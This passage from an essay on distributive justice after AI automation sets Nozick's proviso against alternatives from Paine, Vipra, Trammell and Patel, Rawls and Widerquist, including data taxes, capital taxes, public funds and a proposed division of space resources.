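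The defender might reply that low wages would not matter if machines made food, clothes and medicine almost free. An income of 20 could then buy more than 60 used to, and everyone might be richer than any of the fixed baselines requires. This could well be true of things that machines can make. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, considers things they cannot make, such as land. In his model, the rent on land rises if people spend less in total on the cheap goods, because they use the savings to bid for land, and falls if low prices lead them to buy so much that they spend more. Either way, once this spending has settled, each person's share of the land depends on his share of purchasing power and his share of land ownership. An outsider with very little of either could have plenty to eat and still be unable to afford anywhere to live.

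### Whether the owner could pay, and would

The owner in the example always has enough money to compensate everyone, but this might be harder in a real economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) find that if markets work well and transfers cost nothing, a technology that increases output can always leave everybody better off. If transfers are costly enough, compensating the losers may be impossible, and they would be rational to oppose the technology. If markets work badly, an improvement in production can make things worse even when transfers are free. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that this happened with farming before the Great Depression. Better methods drove down crop prices, farmers could not afford to move to the cities or buy factory goods, and city workers suffered too.

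They are more optimistic about AI. In their long-run model, machines can replace workers and people can build as many machines as they like, so growth is eventually limited by something nobody can produce more of, such as land. The owners of that resource receive all the gains. But taxing land does not reduce the amount of it, so the government could compensate workers without discouraging production. If that is right, compensation would be easiest in the last column of the table, where equal shares would take almost everything the owner has.

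He may not agree to pay, however. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that rich innovators may use their political influence to resist redistribution, and that workers would have little reason to believe innovators who promise to share once they are rich enough. Owners may also come to depend less on workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman use the term "automation breakaway" for the point at which the income from machines generates enough saving to pay for further automation without workers' money. Until then, some of the investment may have to come from workers' savings, so impoverishing workers can slow automation.

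The outsiders might therefore receive 60 a year and still depend entirely on the owner's willingness to keep paying, or on a government strong enough to make him. If the payments stopped, they would have no land to fall back on. Widerquist distinguishes a proviso that protects people's standard of living from one that protects their ability to live independently. John Simmons favours the second, and thinks people should be able to make a living with direct access to resources. Income from the owner, however generous, could not satisfy this condition. Jeremy Waldron objects that Locke took wage labour for granted, and Eric Mack thinks competition among employers gives workers enough freedom. Locke did argue in his *First Treatise* against one person having to depend on another for survival, but Widerquist points out that the passage concerns a single employer rather than several competing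 ones. It is therefore a fairly good guide to near-total capture, though its relevance to an ordinary labour market is doubtful.

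## Choosing another rule where the proviso falls short

Nozick's proviso lets the owner in the example keep 98 percent of output and pay the outsiders nothing, partly because it does not count wages lost to competition. Several writers have proposed rules under which such an owner would owe much more, but only some of these writers criticise the proviso. Widerquist objects to Nozick's baseline, and John Rawls rejected the idea that an economy is just whenever each holding was acquired fairly. The writers on data, capital taxes and space mostly ignore the proviso and start from poverty, inequality or concentrated power.

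### Rent for an enclosed commons

Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Agrarian Justice* (1797) begins close to Nozick. Paine held that nobody born into civilisation should be worse off than if he had been born before it, which is roughly the baseline of life without property. But he thought many of Europe's poor had fallen below that baseline. He also thought everyone was born with a claim on the land. A farmer owned his crops and improvements but owed everyone else a ground rent for the soil. Paine proposed to collect this rent through a 10 percent tax on inherited property and to pay each person fifteen pounds at 21 and ten pounds a year from 50. He regarded the money as a right, so the rich would get it too.

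Vipra (2025), in *AI automation is enclosure*, extends this argument from land to thinking. Her commons is "economically relevant intellectual capacity", meaning people's ability to earn something by using their minds. She counts it as a commons because people develop their abilities together and which abilities pay depends on the economy. On her account, AI companies enclose it when they automate intellectual work and sell it for less than a person would have to charge. She takes the companies' claims about their products at face value, partly because they might exaggerate less if impressive claims led to radical economic policies.

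Between 1793 and 1815, landowners fenced in almost 9 percent of England. Vipra cites an estimate that enclosure raised efficiency by at most 3 or 4 percent, and the people who lost their grazing rights saw little of the gain. Many of them found work in factories, but Vipra expects no equivalent for people whose intellectual work AI takes over, so they could end up with nothing to sell.

Vipra's rent would compensate people for the loss that Nozick left out, but her analogy to enclosure is weakest for that loss. A fence keeps a cow out of a pasture, but a chatbot does not stop anyone from thinking, or even from offering legal advice. The displaced lawyer has lost customers he never had a right to. Vipra describes the loss as one of "de facto rights", while the English commoners lost legal rights. Her complaint about training data is stronger because companies did take the data from people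 without paying, although the people still have what they wrote.

Pricing the commons is even harder. Nobody can measure intellectual capacity, so Vipra would charge for data instead. Nearly everyone contributes data, and one person's share is practically impossible to value. She would tax each gigabyte a company uses to train a model and pay the proceeds to everyone as a basic income. A company would owe the tax even if it made no profit.

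Vipra admits that Paine's 10 percent was fairly arbitrary. A government could set the tax by working backwards from the income it wanted to pay, but the result might be absurd. Suppose companies trained 100 large models a year on 60,000 gigabytes of text each. To give eight billion people $1,000 a year, the tax would have to be about $1.3 million per gigabyte, and companies would presumably start using much less text. She also suggests asking what people themselves would have earned from the commons and subtracting the value of the free time they have gained. Someone who used to earn 60 and values his new free time at 25 would be owed 35, but someone who hated his job might be owed nothing. She is unsure whether these payments would provide a sufficient income, and she leaves the choice of method to politics.

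Data could also stop being a good proxy, as Vipra acknowledges. Developers already train models partly by having them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. A company that needed hardly any human data would owe very little rent, no matter how many people it displaced.

### Taxing or sharing the capital

The progressive global tax that Trammell and Patel propose avoids the problem of pricing a commons, because it is based on the size of a fortune, not its origin. Owners would owe it even if they had built their machines themselves. In the earlier example of two fortunes growing at 18 and 7.5 percent a year, a tax of about 9 percent a year on the faster-growing one would stop the gap from widening.

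A tax on natural resources, by comparison, would not discourage production, and landlords could not avoid it by moving their land abroad. But as Trammell and Patel point out, it can never raise more than the resource rent, because nobody will want to own an acre that earns at most $100 a year if the tax on it is $101. In the economy of 1,000 people, resource rent is 5 percent of output. The government could take all 50,000 of it, and the owner would still have 930,000 a year from his machines. The 50,000 would pay for a decent minimum, but the tax would do little about inequality until resource rent became a much larger share of income.

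Taxing produced capital discourages saving. Growth in rich countries now depends mainly on new technology, so less saving does not slow it permanently, but it would if machines built more machines without human help. Trammell and Patel think the tax is worthwhile despite this, and they would tax large inheritances especially heavily. About half of what people leave behind is money they simply had not spent when they died, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing the living. They also point out that governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work.

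The more serious difficulty is that capital can leave. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. He can put all his new investment in the other country, without shipping any machines abroad. At an interest rate of 5 percent, he would have twice as much there as in the first country in around a decade. At 100 percent it would take less than a year. Robot factories would not need a skilled local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere. Today large countries can punish tax havens. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks that hid American accounts with a 30 percent tax on payments from the US, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce,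 though they call the hope tenuous.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare ways for a state to share money with its citizens, setting aside how it raises the money. It could pay everyone a basic income in cash, or provide basic services such as free food and housing. It could give each citizen capital of their own, such as shares in an index fund. Or it could hold the capital in a public fund and distribute the dividends, as Alaska does. (Norway spends the income from its fund on public services.) They rank most of these options by how much control citizens get over the capital, with basic income near the bottom and personal capital near the top. Shares would also ease the problem of capital flight, because their owners receive dividends wherever the company moves, but the state would first have to acquire the shares.

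A dividend can be generous without giving people any control. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes how the group would like the world to handle advanced AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the scenario includes a citizen's dividend that rises with the production of computing power, from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Citizens would get a share of growth rather than a fixed minimum, but someone else would still run the data centres.

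Libertarians have two good objections to all this. The first is that a person who made his fortune by fair trade owes it to nobody. Nozick compared taxes on earnings to forced labour, because they make people work some hours for other people's purposes. The comparison is much less convincing when machines do the work, although Nozick would still say that the machines belong to someone. The second objection, which seems stronger, is that a public fund large enough to end near-total capture by a company would itself own nearly everything, and citizens would then depend on officials instead. Trammell and Patel partly share this concern. They think the main reason to keep private property after full automation is presumably to keep power widely spread, and that otherwise the state might as well own all the capital.

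### Judging the whole economy

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is about a society's main institutions taken together, including its markets and its laws on tax and property. Under his difference principle, inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. This removes the need to choose a past baseline. An outsider who receives 60 a year has a complaint if some other workable system would have given the worst off 500, even if his grandparents lived on 20.

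Rawls also argued against judging transactions one at a time. In a 1977 essay, he wrote that many separate fair deals can eventually destroy the conditions that made them fair, and that no rule simple enough for individuals to follow would prevent this. The concentration of wealth that Trammell and Patel forecast is such a process, and the historical shadow of Nozick's proviso would apply to it only once someone fell below his low baseline.

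The difference principle might not require very high taxes, however. Suppose the economy of 1,000 people starts with output of 1,000,000 and the government shares its tax revenue equally. A 50 percent tax gives each person 500 in the first year, while a 20 percent tax gives each person 200. If the economy grows by 10 percent a year under the high tax and by 20 percent under the low one, the low tax pays people more from the twelfth year onwards, and the owner keeps four fifths of output. Whether Rawls would prefer the low tax depends on how he would weigh the outsiders alive now against their grandchildren.

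In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls rejected even a generous welfare state if it let a small class keep a near monopoly of productive capital, because that class could come to control politics too. He preferred a "property-owning democracy", which spreads capital widely from the start. So Rawls's theory as a whole rules out near-total capture, even though the difference principle on its own might permit it.

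Nozick's best-known reply concerns the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. A million fans each pay an extra 25 cents to watch him, and he earns $250,000. The fans chose to pay, so Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust if the old one was just. Anyone who wants to preserve a particular distribution has to keep interfering with what people do with their money. An AI owner could make the same argument about his customers. But Chamberlain played the games himself, whereas the heirs in Trammell and Patel's forecast might do nothing except own things. Nozick also complained that Rawls treated goods as if they fell from heaven. If robots made everything, that description would be closer to the truth than it was in 1974.

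A bigger problem in the AI case is that Rawls applied the difference principle only within a single society. Many outsiders may live in countries that own few robots, and Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up once their labour is no longer useful. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls proposed only a limited duty to help poor societies establish decent institutions. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, among others, have argued for applying his ideas worldwide. Unless the principle is extended in some such way, the owner could satisfy it by looking after only his fellow citizens.

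### Living on someone else's payments

Widerquist's own theory, in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), puts freedom before living standards. He thinks a free person must be able to refuse to work for others and still live decently. A peasant with enough land can do this, but a person with no property cannot, because other people own everything he could live on and will let him use it only if he serves them. Widerquist concludes that owners owe him an unconditional income large enough that he can refuse. High wages are not a substitute, because a well-paid worker who cannot afford to quit is still unfree. Under Nozick's proviso, by contrast, higher living standards can make up for lost independence.

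This theory fits full automation imperfectly, because Widerquist is mainly concerned with owners who need workers, and an owner of robots has no reason to force anyone to work. An outsider with a modest income could refuse any job, but refusing would no longer give him the bargaining power it gives a worker today. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom explains the problem better. Pettit thinks people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By this standard, a payment of any size would be inadequate if the owner could stop it at will.

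Trammell and Ho are less pessimistic about the same danger. Rich countries already support many people who do not work, including the elderly and the disabled, and the rest of the population punishes anyone who cheats on the taxes that fund this support. Trammell and Ho think this could continue after automation. It might, but pensioners today have working relatives whom governments cannot easily ignore.

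For people who want a firmer guarantee, Trammell and Ho describe an extreme version of basic capital in which each citizen owns some valuable machinery and can shut it down or destroy it. Switching off a machine would work like a strike. They acknowledge that this could be immensely risky. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some political power because they could still do damage. A reader of their essay replied that if this worked, governments would see large free populations as a threat and might want to reduce them. That seems a good reason not to rely on people's ability to do damage.

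A payment could therefore meet the demand for independence only if the owner had no power to stop it. People would be more independent if they owned land or machines they could run themselves, and Trammell and Ho point out that they could use a basic income to buy a family farm. Even a farmer needs courts and police to protect his title, so complete independence is probably too much to ask. It would still help if the outsiders did not all depend on the same owner. But people can lose this independence by selling their farms and shares. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russians received vouchers for state companies, many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy.

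### Dividing space before anyone claims it

The same problem is central to a dispute over the epilogue to the AI Futures Project's scenario, which divides up space before companies can claim it. Everyone receives a claim to space resources and may sell it, so people who were rich before advanced AI can use their assets on Earth to buy other people's galaxies. The project treats the resulting inequality as tolerable, since even the poorest would be rich by 2026 standards. It also considers a waiting period before sales and distributing the resources gradually, with a tenth released at once, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project kept all this out of the main text because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange.

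Such a rule fixes a flaw in the proviso that is especially important in space. The proviso applies only when somebody takes something, and by the time outsiders can show that too little remains, one company may be too powerful to be forced to give anything back. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that whoever first seized the solar system's unowned resources could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent superiority, perhaps with a billion times as much energy.

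In July 2026, a critic of the epilogue argued that even its version of equality would not last. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and energy would determine how long a mind could keep running. The poor would therefore have much shorter lives, not just fewer luxuries. The critic proposed a thousand-year ban on selling, leasing or borrowing against shares. American law already stops people from signing away their Social Security benefits. The critic would also allocate only the space within 1,000 light-years now, and leave each shell beyond that to a later competition or civic process. If people expected all property to be frozen when advanced AI arrived, they would have a strong reason to grab what they could beforehand and to resist safety measures that slowed them down.

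Another reader of the scenario doubted that most people would sell their claims, or even could, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of them. This reasoning seems backwards, because if most owners wanted to sell, the price would fall and each rich buyer could get more galaxies for the same money.

Libertarians object that unsaleable shares prevent trades both sides want. Someone who would rather have a comfortable house now than a galaxy in a million years is worse off if the law makes him keep the galaxy. A ban on permanent sales might still be justified if his descendants had to live with his choice, but that is a reason to let him sell the income for his own lifetime. Allocation in stages has a different weakness, which is that people could copy themselves or raise large numbers of loyal descendants to claim more in the later rounds. The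 critic suggests counting all copies of one person as a single claimant, which would help with copies but not with descendants.

It is also unclear who has the authority to divide up space. Locke avoided this question on Earth by arguing that people would starve if they had to wait for everyone's consent. Nobody needs another galaxy to survive, so there is more time to seek consent. Existing law gives only a partial answer. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies as national territory. The later Moon Agreement calls for an international system to share the Moon's resources among all countries, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* discusses the agreement in a defence of space as a commons.

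American policy has been moving towards letting whoever reaches resources in space use them. Salter (2026) reports in *How do we settle the final frontier?* that on November 3 the White House declared the solar system open to development and permanent settlement by American citizens. SpaceX has described plans for factories on the Moon that would build satellites from lunar material. A company could start using resources on a large scale well before governments agree on how to share them.

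Even an agreed division might be impossible to enforce across great distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. Punishment would come too late, so the probes would need to carry superintelligent monitors from the start. Whoever designed those monitors would have a great deal of power over everyone's share.
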